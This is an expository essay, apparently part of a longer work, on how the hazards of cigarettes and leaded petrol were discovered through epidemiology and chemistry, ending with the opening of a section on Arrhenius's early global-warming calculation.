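Molina and Rowland calculated what CFCs would do to ozone before anyone had measured any damage. Nobody made such a calculation for cigarettes, and researchers discovered the hazard by counting people who were already ill with diseases that take decades to develop.

In the nineteenth century people mostly smoked pipes and cigars. The automatic rolling machine then made cigarettes cheap. *Maintaining momentum*, an article on lung cancer in the United States, dates the machine to the 1880s. Cigarette smoking took another generation to spread. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) reports that cigarettes had become common among young British men by the end of the First World War.

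Lung cancer was once rare. Proctor's *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link* reports about 140 cases in the entire medical literature up to 1900, and adds that professors who came across a case sometimes told their students they might never see another. In England and Wales, recorded deaths from the disease then rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947.

Many doctors thought lung cancer appeared to be rising because they were getting better at recognising it. Others blamed dust from newly tarred roads, poison gas from the First World War or the influenza of 1918. Isaac Adler, whose 1912 book was the first on lung cancer, mentioned tobacco as a possible cause but thought it too early to judge. The British statistician Percy Stocks later showed that better diagnosis could not explain the whole rise, because deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities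 with the best hospitals.

### The case-control study

In a *case-control study*, researchers find people who have a disease (the cases) and similar people who don't (the controls), then ask both groups about their past. The method is quick because the cases are already ill, and it suits rare diseases because researchers don't have to follow thousands of healthy people and wait for a few to get sick.

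Franz Hermann Müller of Cologne published the first such study of smoking and lung cancer in 1939. Of his 86 male patients, 3 were non-smokers and 56 smoked heavily, compared with 14 non-smokers and 31 heavy smokers among 86 healthy men of similar ages. Eberhard Schairer and Eric Schöniger in Jena confirmed the pattern with a more ambitious study in 1943. English-speaking scientists rarely cited either study until much later, partly because of the war, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*.

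Five more studies appeared in 1950. The best known is by Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician. Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, reported on interviews with patients in twenty London hospitals. For each lung cancer patient, the interviewers looked for a patient without cancer who was of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital. These are the figures for men:

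| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer patients | 647 | 2 |
| Patients without cancer | 622 | 27 |

The table can't tell us a smoker's risk of lung cancer, because Doll and Hill decided how many patients of each kind to include. But it does allow a comparison of odds. Among the cancer patients there were 647 smokers to 2 non-smokers, or about 324 to 1. Among the controls there were 622 to 27, or about 23 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives the *odds ratio*:

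(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14

For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the *relative risk*, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. Among these men, smoking was therefore associated with roughly fourteen times the risk of lung cancer.

The ratio of 14 is much less precise than it looks because it depends on only two non-smokers with lung cancer. If the interviewers had found four, the ratio would have been 7. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to about 60. Even so, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a million times. The estimate is imprecise because 96 percent of the controls had smoked, which left few non-smokers to compare. Doll and Hill therefore also compared light smokers with heavy ones. Of the smokers with lung cancer, 26 percent smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, against 13.5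 percent of the smokers without cancer.

Another worry was that the interviewers usually knew who had lung cancer and might have questioned those patients harder. Doll and Hill could test this because doctors had wrongly told the interviewers that 209 patients had lung cancer. These patients' smoking habits matched those of the other patients without the disease. Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important cause of lung cancer.

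Few of their colleagues were convinced. *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) quotes Doll, who was surprised by the "great reluctance" of most cancer researchers and physicians to accept the result. Statistical evidence had low standing in medicine at the time. *Medicine and the Public* describes how, for this reason, Ernest Kennaway's earlier work linking cigarettes to lung cancer carried little weight.

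### Following the doctors

The obvious next step was a *cohort study*, in which researchers record people's habits and then wait to see what happens to them. This takes far longer than a case-control study, but illness can't bias answers that people gave years before they got sick. It also covers every cause of death, whereas a case-control study covers only the diseases that researchers chose at the start.

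In 1951 Doll and Hill sent a questionnaire to Britain's doctors and obtained usable answers from two thirds of them, including 34,439 men. Doctors were easy to trace because they had to stay on the medical register to practise. The first results, published in June 1954, confirmed the excess of lung cancer among smokers. After four and a half years, the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers and 166 per 100,000 among men who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day.

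The study ran for fifty years, with repeated questionnaires, and lost track of fewer than 1 percent of the men it set out to follow to the end. By its end, Doll and colleagues had found that men born between 1900 and 1930 who kept smoking cigarettes died about ten years younger than lifelong non-smokers. Those who stopped at 60 gained about three years, and those who stopped at 30 gained about ten. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) found that smoking was significantly related to 11 of the 13 types of cancer that an international agency had attributed to it.

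### Fisher's hidden cause

R. A. Fisher, who had invented much of modern statistics, was the most formidable critic. Neither kind of study assigns people to smoke at random, so smokers may differ from nonsmokers in ways nobody has measured. In letters and articles collected as *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, Fisher (1959) suggested that some genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. If so, smokers could have higher rates of lung cancer even if cigarettes were harmless.

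Fisher had some evidence for the first half of this idea. In German data, 24 percent of identical male twin pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, against 51 percent of non-identical pairs. One reply was that identical twins copy each other. Fisher then obtained British data on 27 pairs of identical twins separated at or soon after birth, and 23 of the pairs had similar habits. He also pointed out that lung cancer patients in Doll and Hill's interviews reported inhaling slightly less often than the controls did. By the reasoning used to blame smoking, he wrote, inhaling must protect people from cancer. Doll and Hill had acknowledged this anomaly in 1950 and could only suggest that where smoke particles settle might explain it.

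Fisher was right that a hidden common cause could produce a correlation between smoking and cancer. The American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five co-authors replied in 1959 by asking how strong that cause would have to be. *Smoking and lung cancer* (reprinted in 2009) argued that smokers' excess risk was too large for any plausible candidate to explain.

The reasoning takes only a little algebra. Suppose that cigarettes do nothing, and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k*. A share *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers carry it. Smokers will then appear to have this relative risk:

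(1 + *p*₁(*k* − 1)) ÷ (1 + *p*₀(*k* − 1))

This expression can never exceed *p*₁ ÷ *p*₀, however large *k* becomes. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so to explain this, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 45 percent of smokers had it, at most 5 percent of non-smokers could. The expression can't exceed *k* either, so the gene would also have to multiply the risk at least ninefold. *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes Cornfield's conclusion that "no such agent has been found or suggested".

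These conditions are only minimums, and a real gene would have to exceed them for Fisher's explanation to work. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) combines the two requirements and applies them to an early American cohort with a relative risk of 10.73. If the gene's links to smoking and to cancer were equally strong, each would have to be about 21-fold.

Fisher turned out to be partly right. Geneticists have since found variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and lung cancer. But at a given level of smoking, carrying two copies raises the odds of lung cancer only 1.7-fold, according to *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026). By Cornfield's argument, such a gene could make harmless cigarettes look at most about 1.7 times as risky, even if every smoker and no non-smoker carried it. A large American study had matched smokers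 with similar non-smokers. In 122 of the pairs, exactly one man died of lung cancer. He was the smoker in 110 pairs and the non-smoker in 12, a ratio of about 9 (*Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies*, 2026).

A large ratio doesn't prove causation by itself. Zhang and Small also describe how the chemist Linus Pauling came to believe that vitamin C could treat cancer. Terminal patients who received it lived about 210 days, compared with 50 for the controls, but doctors had apparently declared the first group terminal at a much earlier stage. Randomised trials later found no benefit. For smoking, time trends also supported a causal link. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* attributes the rejection of Fisher's genetic explanation in the 1950s mainly to these trends, since lung cancer had become common within a few decades and human genes do not change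 that fast. Fisher replied that genes were never meant to explain the rise, but he then needed a second unknown cause to account for it. A direct test came only in 1996, when a study of identical twins with different smoking habits found more lung cancer in the twins who smoked.

### A rare cancer and a common heart disease

Smoking was easy to connect with lung cancer because nonsmokers rarely got it. Its effect on the heart was much harder to see. The following invented figures compare a rare disease whose risk smoking multiplies by 14 with a common one whose risk it multiplies by 1.5.

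| | Rare disease | Common disease |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths per 100,000 non-smokers | 10 | 600 |
| Relative risk for smokers | 14 | 1.5 |
| Yearly deaths per 100,000 smokers | 140 | 900 |
| Extra deaths from smoking | 130 | 300 |
| Share of smokers' deaths from the disease that smoking caused | 93% | 33% |

Smoking kills more than twice as many people through the common disease as through the rare one. Yet a surgeon would be more likely to notice the rare disease, because nearly every patient would be a smoker and older colleagues would remember hardly any cases. Deaths from the common disease would look familiar and be only somewhat more frequent. The extra death rate among smokers is the background rate multiplied by one less than the relative risk, so a hazard with a small relative risk can still kill enormous numbers of people if the disease is common.

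Doll and Hill's table shows how much the size of the effect matters. If smoking had raised the risk only 1.5-fold, they would have expected about 18 non-smokers among their 649 male cases, against 27 among the controls. Chance quite often produces a gap that large. Cornfield's defence would also have been weak, because a hidden cause would have needed only 1.5-fold links. Zhang and Small give an example of how such findings can fail to hold up. A study of pregnant women linked moderate caffeine intake to a 2.3-fold risk of a low-birth-weight baby, with a confidence interval that began at 1.1. In a later trial, switching coffee drinkers to decaffeinated coffee made no difference to birth weight.

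Doll and Hill's data included 166 patients with heart and circulatory disease. These patients' smoking habits did not differ significantly from those of people with other diseases, so Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was linked specifically to lung cancer. The comparison was a poor test for heart disease because the other patients included people with lung conditions that smoking also causes. For the same reason, their ratio of 14 for lung cancer was, if anything, probably too low.

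Cohort studies corrected this quickly because they counted all deaths. In an American study of 188,000 men, heart disease was the most common cause of death among those who smoked two or more packets a day, according to a 1955 newspaper report, *Cause of Lung Cancer*. In the fifty-year results from the British doctors, heart disease caused by narrowed arteries accounted for about a quarter of the extra deaths among smokers, and lung cancer and chronic obstructive lung disease together accounted for another quarter. If smoking had damaged only the heart, cigarettes would still have been among the deadliest products ever sold, but researchers might have taken decades longer to discover the harm.

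### What latency hid

In 1950 Doll and Hill put the gap between taking up smoking and developing lung cancer at 20 to 50 years. Peto (1976), in *The Biology of Cancer*, gave the usual rule that the rate of new cases rises with the fourth or fifth power of the time since a person started smoking. Someone who has smoked for forty years therefore has between 256 and 1,024 times the smoking-related rate of someone who has smoked for ten. Even a brilliant epidemiologist studying new smokers in 1925 would have found almost no sign of the harm.

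Fisher also failed to account for latency when he argued that smoking could not explain the rise in lung cancer. His reason was that women's smoking had grown much faster than men's over the previous fifty years, while lung cancer had grown faster in men. But Peto pointed out that women had taken up cigarettes about thirty years after men. Few of the women old enough to develop lung cancer in the 1950s had therefore smoked for long.

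The same delay made researchers underestimate the total harm long after they had identified it. Among British doctors aged 70 to 89 in the 1950s, cigarette smokers had a death rate only 16 percent higher than non-smokers. These men were born around 1875, and most had not started smoking cigarettes heavily in their youth. By the 1990s, smokers in that age group had almost three times the death rate of non-smokers. *Mortality in relation to smoking* (1976), Doll and Peto's twenty-year report on the study, estimated that smoking would kill between a third and a half of cigarette smokers. The later estimate was about half, and Cancer Research UK's *50 year tobacco study shows smokers lose a decade of life* (2004) gives two thirds for men born around 1920 who kept smoking.

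The harm took about 65 years to detect, counting from the rolling machine to the studies of 1950, or a little over thirty counting from when cigarettes became common among young British men. Treating Müller's study as the first sound evidence would shorten each figure by eleven years, but that study was small, and Doll and Hill did not regard such studies as conclusive. Most of the delay was latency, and better researchers could probably have saved only a decade or two. Latency doesn't shrink when a product spreads faster, so a faster launch would only have meant more smokers by the time the first cancers appeared.

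Animal experiments could produce evidence without waiting decades for smokers to fall ill. In 1931 the Argentine researcher Angel Roffo produced tumours by smearing condensed tobacco smoke on rabbits' skin, and he later identified cancer-causing compounds in the smoke. But tumours in rabbits couldn't show how many people smoking would kill. Most physicians paid attention to such experiments only when Ernst Wynder and his colleagues obtained similar results with mice in 1953, after the human studies had made the question urgent.

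### Where the method came from

The evidence that smoking was hazardous came from public health and statistics. The engineers who built cigarette-making machines contributed nothing to it, because their work required no knowledge of cancer. By the early twentieth century, doctors in most rich countries certified the cause of each death, which made the rise in lung cancer visible. Stocks and Kennaway persuaded the Medical Research Council to take the rise seriously. Kinlen (2005), in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*, recalls that Hill hired Doll after seeing how thoroughly he had traced men for a study of stomach ulcers. Hill and Doll used an exact test devised by Fisher to rule out chance in their table of smokers and non-smokers.

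None of this research needed advanced equipment. A case-control study takes patients, a questionnaire and some arithmetic, so a determined doctor could have run one well before 1939. This counts against the idea that growing capability exposes hazards. Earlier researchers lacked enough victims to study and a reason to trust statistics about them.

Tobacco companies eventually had relevant expertise. According to Proctor, researchers at Brown and Williamson found the carcinogen benzpyrene in cigarette smoke in 1952, and by the end of the decade manufacturers had identified several dozen carcinogens. In 1953 the American Tobacco Company sponsored secret animal tests to learn whether the paper or the tobacco was to blame, and found that it was the tobacco. So people who understood the product could discover its hazard, but they did so late and kept the results private.

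In public, the companies worked to make the evidence look unsettled. Executives of the largest American manufacturers met in New York in December 1953, after the mouse experiments had lowered their share prices. The companies then funded advertisements and friendly research, and urged more study of what they called a controversy. Some of the industry's research was bad. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes two American Tobacco Company studies that found no extra deaths among its heavily smoking workers. The studies compared the workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job, and did not record who smoked.

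The tobacco industry's campaign began too late to prevent the discovery that smoking causes lung cancer, but it probably slowed acceptance of the finding. In a 1960 poll, only a third of American doctors agreed that cigarettes were a major cause of lung cancer. In 1973 an industry trade group found that one of its films cut the share of viewers who believed smoking causes lung cancer from 75 to 57 percent. The makers of leaded petrol were in a stronger position because they controlled most of the research on lead for decades.

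Proctor estimates that smoking killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century and will kill several times as many in this one. His rule of thumb is one death for every million cigarettes, about 25 years after people smoke them. World consumption reached roughly 6 trillion a year soon after 2000, which implies about 6 million deaths a year in the late 2020s. Most of the people who will die from smoking this century began after 1950. Many of them could still avoid it by quitting, since British doctors who stopped at 50 halved their extra risk and those who stopped at 30 avoided almost all of it.

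## Leaded petrol: an old poison whose slow effects needed new instruments

People learned what cigarettes did only when smokers fell ill, but they knew lead was poisonous many centuries before leaded petrol existed. Roman writers described how the metal's fumes weakened people, and in 1786 Benjamin Franklin wrote in a letter of "how long a useful Truth may be known" before people act on it. Kovarik's history of leaded petrol, *Ethyl* (2005), quotes the letter and describes the work of Alice Hamilton, an American physician who made her name by finding over 500 cases of lead poisoning in Illinois.

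When General Motors put lead into petrol in 1923, anyone could find out that a large dose of lead was dangerous, but nobody knew what small doses would do to a whole population over many years. It took more than half a century to learn that.

### A poison goes on sale

A petrol engine squeezes fuel and air before a spark lights them. Squeezing harder gets more power from the same fuel, but the mixture may burn too violently, which makes the engine knock. In December 1921 the laboratory of Thomas Midgley, who later developed CFCs, found that a liquid called tetraethyl lead stopped the knock. Two to four grams treated a gallon of petrol and cost about a penny. The companies that sold it called it "Ethyl" and kept the word "lead" off the label.

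Several scientists warned them before the launch. Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger, Midgley answered that the company had considered the matter very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Sales began two months after Midgley received a medal from the American Chemical Society.

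Workers making the concentrated liquid soon began to hallucinate and die. In October 1924 five men from one New Jersey refinery died within a week, some after fighting imaginary insects while in straitjackets. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counted 13 to 15 deaths at three plants, while Kovarik's figures add up to at least 19.

These deaths did not settle whether leaded petrol endangered the public, because drivers used the compound diluted more than a thousandfold. The companies stressed this with good reason, but their evidence that the diluted product was safe was poor. General Motors had paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to engine exhaust, under a contract that let the company control the release of the results. Hamilton and others objected that the experimenters had kept the cages well ventilated and prevented the build-up of lead dust, which was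 the main worry on a busy street.

### Seven months to judge a slow poison

The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925, and the manufacturers suspended sales. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, quote the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who predicted there that the harm would develop so slowly that almost every driver would be buying leaded petrol before anyone "awakens to the situation". Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, called the additive an "apparent gift of God".

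According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Joseph Aub, a Harvard specialist in lead poisoning, calculated that adding lead to all of the country's petrol would release 50,000 tons of lead a year. Aub did not know whether that would poison anyone, but thought somebody should prove that it wouldn't before sales resumed. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor working for the industry, promised that the companies would stop selling the product as soon as anyone showed an actual hazard. They disagreed about who had to produce the evidence, and Kehoe's position prevailed.

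The conference asked for a publicly funded committee of seven experts to report by 1 January. The investigators did not have time to expose new people and wait, so they looked for men in Ohio who had already used the fuel for a couple of years, as the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) explains. They examined 252 men, and their tests included measuring the lead in the men's faeces. The last column gives the share of men with more than 0.1 milligrams of lead per gram of ash.

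| Group | Men | Above 0.1 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | 35% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 34% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | 47% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 71% |
| Workers in two factories with dangerous lead dust | 61 | 98% |

The study was careful for its day. The doctors examining the men did not know who had used which fuel, and the factory workers were included to check that the tests could detect lead. Garage workers who handled leaded petrol had absorbed a little more lead, but none had clear symptoms. The Surgeon General's committee (1926) concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol if it was properly regulated.

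The committee also warned that longer experience might reveal "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character", and that widespread use might create quite different conditions. It urged Congress to pay for the investigation to continue. The Public Health Service never did the research, and according to Needleman and Gee, the industry paid for every study of tetraethyl lead over the next forty years.

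A study like this could not have settled whether low doses were harmful. Lead builds up in bone over decades, and these men had typically used the fuel for two years. They were all adults fit enough to work, whereas children absorb more lead and their brains are still developing. The doctors were also looking for signs of poisoning, such as weak wrists, and not for a slight loss of ability. Even if they had given the drivers intelligence tests, and leaded petrol had lowered scores by five points, the committee would more likely than not have missed the effect. Individual scores vary so much that, with groups of 77 and 36, the measured difference would have been uncertain by about six points either way.

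A further problem was that a third of the drivers who had never used leaded petrol, shown in the table's first row, were also above the line. Ten government laboratory employees with no known exposure had lead in every sample too. The committee concluded that such amounts might be called normal.

### The wrong zero

Kehoe had already met this puzzle. For the 1925 conference he had collected samples from men at an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had ever sold leaded petrol, and found lead in all ten of the unexposed men tested so far. Aub did not accept that this was normal. He had analysed bones from 26 amputees and detected no lead in ten of them. Howard Haggard of Yale told the conference that if everyone now excreted lead, there must be a serious hazard.

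Kehoe was right about the measurement itself. Patterson later explained in *Lead Pollution* that the methods of Aub's time could detect lead only in badly contaminated people. Kehoe used more sensitive ones, other researchers confirmed his results, and he gained a reputation for correcting the experts. But he then argued that lead found in everyone must be natural and that natural lead must be harmless, so his more sensitive methods made the danger look smaller.

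Critics objected that Kehoe's comparison groups, especially workers in the same factory who did not handle tetraethyl lead, might also have been exposed. Kehoe therefore went to a farming village outside Mexico City, far from cars and industry, and found lead there too. The villagers ate from glazed pottery, a well-known source of lead. Kehoe found lead in their dishes but dismissed its importance.

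An invented example shows how much this mattered. Suppose a human body naturally contains 1 unit of lead, modern life adds 99, and a job in a garage adds another 20. The garage worker carries only 20 percent more lead than his neighbours, but 120 times as much as his distant ancestors. If the 99 units from modern life do harm, comparing him with his neighbours can't reveal it, because they have suffered the same harm. Doll and Hill found it hard enough to measure the risk of smoking when 96 percent of their comparison group smoked, and with lead everyone in the comparison group had been exposed.

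Kehoe built two more principles on this one. He held that the body excretes as much lead as it absorbs, so ordinary exposure cannot do damage, and that people are perfectly healthy until the lead in their blood passes a sharp threshold. Adults do excrete most of the lead they absorb, and obvious poisoning does need a large dose, but neither fact showed that a small dose was safe.

The mistake lasted because almost nobody could correct it. Kehoe was Ethyl's medical director, and General Motors, DuPont and Ethyl had paid for his laboratory in Cincinnati. According to Needleman, industry supplied virtually all the money for lead research over the next fifty years, and most of it went to Kehoe. Unlike the tobacco companies, which had to cast doubt on other people's findings, the lead industry had few independent findings to dispute. In 1959 the Public Health Service even raised its recommended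 maximum for lead in petrol.

### The age of the Earth

Clair Patterson found the error while trying to date rocks. He had learned about mass spectrometers, which separate atoms by weight, when he worked on the atomic bomb. In 1948, as a graduate student in Chicago, he began measuring lead to work out the age of the Earth.

Uranium slowly turns into lead at a known rate. Two kinds of uranium produce two isotopes of lead (atoms of the same element with different weights), so the mix of isotopes in a rock changes as it ages. To calculate an age from the mix, Patterson had to know the starting mix. Iron meteorites contain hardly any uranium, so their lead should still have the mix it had when the solar system formed. But the samples contained so little lead that traces of lead from dust, glassware or chemicals could ruin the result.

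*Clair Cameron Patterson* (Tilton, 1998), a memoir by a fellow student, describes how Patterson spent years getting rid of these traces. After moving to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), he built a laboratory that set a new standard of cleanliness, with filtered air and purified chemicals. In 1953 he measured the meteorite lead, which put the Earth's age at about 4.55 billion years.

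He then used the same skills on ocean sediments. In 1962 he and Tsaihwa Chow calculated that people were releasing about eighty times as much lead each year as the ocean floor was taking up. The following year he and Mitsunobu Tatsumoto found three to ten times more lead at the surface than in deep water. Most elements show the opposite pattern. Deep water mixes slowly with the surface, so this suggested that the extra lead had arrived recently.

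In 1965 Patterson studied lead in people. Caltech's *Lead*, a magazine summary from that October, gives his main estimates. The average American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead and absorbed it at about 30 times the natural rate. Average blood contained 0.25 parts per million, and recognisable poisoning began at 0.5 to 0.8, only two or three times as much.

Patterson had no uncontaminated human to test, so he estimated the natural levels from the behaviour of similar metals. Plants take up calcium more readily than heavier metals such as barium, and animals do the same with their food, so the amount of heavier metal relative to calcium falls at each step up the food chain. Assuming that lead behaved similarly, he estimated that calcium was 2,000 times as abundant as lead in soil but about 500,000 times as abundant in an uncontaminated mammal. This implied that an older adult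 would naturally carry about 2 milligrams of lead, compared with several hundred in modern Americans.

Kehoe refereed Patterson's paper and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. He told the editor that Patterson was "woefully ignorant" of the biology. Some of the criticism was fair, because Patterson's baseline was an extrapolation, and showing that people contained far more lead than their ancestors did not show that the extra lead made them ill. But Kehoe's case also depended on a baseline that was worse than Patterson's.

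Patterson later wrote to Needleman that visitors from Ethyl had offered him research money in return for favourable results. After he refused, he lost long-standing funding from the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

### Old ice and fresh tuna

Patterson used Greenland snow to establish a baseline for lead. Each year's snowfall buries the last and traps whatever was in the air, so old layers show what the atmosphere contained before there was much industry. Collecting clean samples meant digging shafts and trenches into the ice. In *Lead Pollution*, Patterson reported that the snow already held 25 times the natural concentration of lead at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and 150 times by about 1940. The concentration roughly tripled over the next two decades.

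Lead contamination goes back to ancient silver mining, but it rose most steeply when the use of leaded petrol was growing quickly. Other teams then reported plenty of lead in very old ice, which would have restored credibility to Kehoe's view. Ng and Patterson, in *Natural concentrations of lead in ancient Arctic and Antarctic ice* (1981), tested similar samples by chiselling away successive layers from the outside in. The surface of the Greenland cores held about a million nanograms of lead per kilogram, and the centre about 1.4. Nearly all the lead in the samples had come from drilling and handling. Ng and Patterson confirmed that concentrations in Greenland had risen about 300-fold in 3,000 years, almost entirely because of industry.

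Patterson found the same fault in ordinary food testing. A government fisheries laboratory had reported 400 nanograms of lead per gram in fresh tuna and 700 in canned tuna, so the cans' lead solder seemed to have less than doubled the amount. In 1980 Dorothy Settle and Patterson measured 0.3 in fresh tuna and 1,400 in canned, an increase of more than 4,000-fold. The government laboratory had missed this increase because most of the lead it measured in fresh tuna was contamination from the laboratory itself.

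### Milk teeth

Evidence of harm had to come from medicine. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers reported that children who seemed to have recovered from lead poisoning later had lasting behavioural problems. This raised the possibility that lead also harmed children who never had obvious symptoms, but for decades few people investigated it. US government money for such research became available only in the 1970s.

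Herbert Needleman, who wrote the account of Kehoe and Patterson cited above, asked schoolchildren in two towns near Boston for the milk teeth they had shed, because teeth store lead over years while blood mostly shows recent exposure. More than 2,000 children supplied them. His team then gave detailed tests to 58 children with a lot of lead in their teeth and 100 with little. In 1979 they reported an average IQ of about 102 in the high-lead group and 107 in the low-lead group. Teachers who did not know the lead results had also rated the children's behaviour in class. The more lead a child's teeth contained, the more often the teacher described the child as distractible or disorganised.

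A five-point difference in IQ matters a good deal across a population, though it would hardly be noticeable in one child and industry representatives called it insignificant. If the average falls from 100 to 95 and the spread stays the same, the share of people below 70 rises from 2.3 to 4.8 percent, and the share above 130 falls from 2.3 to 1 percent.

The finding was open to serious objections. Poor families were more likely to live near heavy traffic and in old houses with peeling lead paint, and their children may have scored lower for other reasons. Needleman had adjusted for several such differences, including parents' intelligence, but imprecise measurements could have left some of their influence in the results. Cornfield's argument about smoking did little to rule this out, because a fairly weak hidden cause could produce a gap of five points. Critics also questioned how Needleman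 had chosen which children to include. *The great scare about lead*, a blog post hostile to the petrol ban, quotes a government expert panel's initial finding that his studies "neither support nor refute" the hypothesis. The post blames political pressure for the panel's later change of mind, but omits that Needleman had reanalysed the data in response to the criticism and still found the effect. In the early 1990s two psychologists who had testified for the lead industry accused him of misconduct. Official inquiries found errors in how he had described his methods but cleared him of the charge.

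The evidence that lead lowers children's IQ no longer depends on Needleman's study. Other researchers followed children from birth in several countries, measuring their blood repeatedly. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined seven of these studies, covering 1,333 children. IQ fell by an average of 3.9 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and by another 1.9 points as it rose to 20. The first few micrograms did the most damage, which is nearly the opposite of Kehoe's claim that lead was harmless below a threshold. Patterson put the average American's blood lead in 1965 at 0.25 parts per million, or roughly 25 micrograms per decilitre.

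### What happened when the lead went away

In 1970 General Motors announced that its new cars would have catalytic converters to clean their exhaust. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so these cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of what people believed about lead's effects on children. The US government also began to reduce the lead in other petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, according to Needleman and Gee, the lead used in American petrol fell by half and average blood lead fell by 37 percent. *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review in a World Health Organization journal, notes that the two declines matched closely in national surveys.

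Other sources of lead, such as food cans, were also declining, so petrol may not account for the whole fall. But Kehoe had told the Senate in 1966 that people had never been able to escape absorbing lead, and ten years later a change in petrol was removing much of the lead from their blood.

Leaded petrol first went on sale in 1923. It took 42 years to show how contaminated people were and 56 to produce good evidence that ordinary exposure harmed children. Latency explains little of the delay, because the children in Needleman's study were still in primary school. Intelligence tests existed before 1923, and chemists could already measure fairly large amounts of lead in the body. A study of teeth did not need Patterson's clean laboratory, since it only had to compare children with more lead and children with less. Somebody with independent money and a reason to look could probably have done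 one in the 1940s.

Patterson's measurements gave researchers a reason to test healthy children for lead's effects. Such testing had seemed pointless as long as everyone's lead looked natural, but he showed that these children were exposed to a hundred times the natural amount. This supports the optimists' claim that better science uncovers dangers, although the science came from dating meteorites, not from making fuel. It gives much less support to their claim about timing, because doctors had identified the danger before the first gallon was sold. The better instruments mainly showed how large the danger was, and only after two generations of children had grown up with it.

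### Counting the cost

Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, although many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, an average of 2.6 each. They put the average loss for people born in the late 1960s at about six points.

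Deaths from lead are harder to count because lead raises blood pressure and damages arteries, and many of its victims, like many of smoking's, appear to die of ordinary heart disease. The Global Burden of Disease project, an international effort to estimate causes of death, attributed about 900,000 deaths in 2019 to lead. In 2023, Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana of the World Bank estimated 5.5 million for the same year, with a range of 2.3 to 8.3 million. Their figure is much higher mainly because they included damage to the heart and arteries that does not come from raised blood pressure. They also estimated that young children lost 765 million IQ points in 2019 because of lead.

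The figures for 2019 cover lead from all sources, including paint, cookware and battery recycling, and nobody can say exactly how much of it was lead from old petrol that is still in the soil. The American estimate is limited by the lack of any nationally representative survey of blood lead before 1976. McFarland and his colleagues therefore had to reconstruct earlier generations' exposure largely from how much leaded petrol the country had burned.

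## Global warming: a correct forecast made long before the damage

The wider harm from leaded petrol came to light only decades after it went on sale. By contrast, a Swedish scientist calculated in 1896 how much the Earth would warm with more carbon dioxide (CO₂), a gas that comes from burning coal, oil and natural gas. People had hardly begun to warm the planet by then. Over the next eighty years, others repeated the calculation with better data and came close to the modern answer. It is hard to think of another widespread technology whose main side effect anyone forecast so early or so well.

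Sunlight passes fairly easily through the air and warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. Water vapour and CO₂ absorb much of this radiation and send part of it back down. Anderson, Hawkins and Jones (2016), in *CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming*, put the average surface temperature at 14°C and the temperature without this greenhouse effect at about −21°C. By 1861, Eunice Foote in America and John Tyndall in London had shown experimentally that CO₂ absorbs heat.

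### A year of tedious sums

While trying to explain the ice ages, Svante Arrhenius asked in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* (1896) how far CO₂ would have to fall to freeze northern Europe, and also calculated the effect of an increase.

Arrhenius needed to know how much infrared radiation the air absorbs. He worked this out from the American physicist Samuel Langley's measurements of the heat arriving from the full moon at different heights in the sky. A low moon shines through more air than a high one, so the difference in heat shows how much the air absorbs. Arrhenius then divided the map into blocks of 10 degrees of latitude by 20 of longitude and estimated the temperature and humidity of each in every season.

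He made each calculation in two stages. First he worked out how much a change in CO₂ would warm a place if the water vapour in the air stayed the same. But warmer air holds more vapour, which traps more heat, so he raised the vapour to match the new temperature and calculated again. Climate models still include this feedback.

Arrhenius calculated that doubling CO₂ would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C, with the least warming near the equator. He also noticed that each doubling adds roughly the same number of degrees. That rule has held up better than his estimate of the warming, which was too high. Anderson and colleagues suspect the error came from Langley's instrument, which was accurate only for wavelengths below 3 micrometres, while one of the main bands in which CO₂ absorbs heat is at 15 micrometres.

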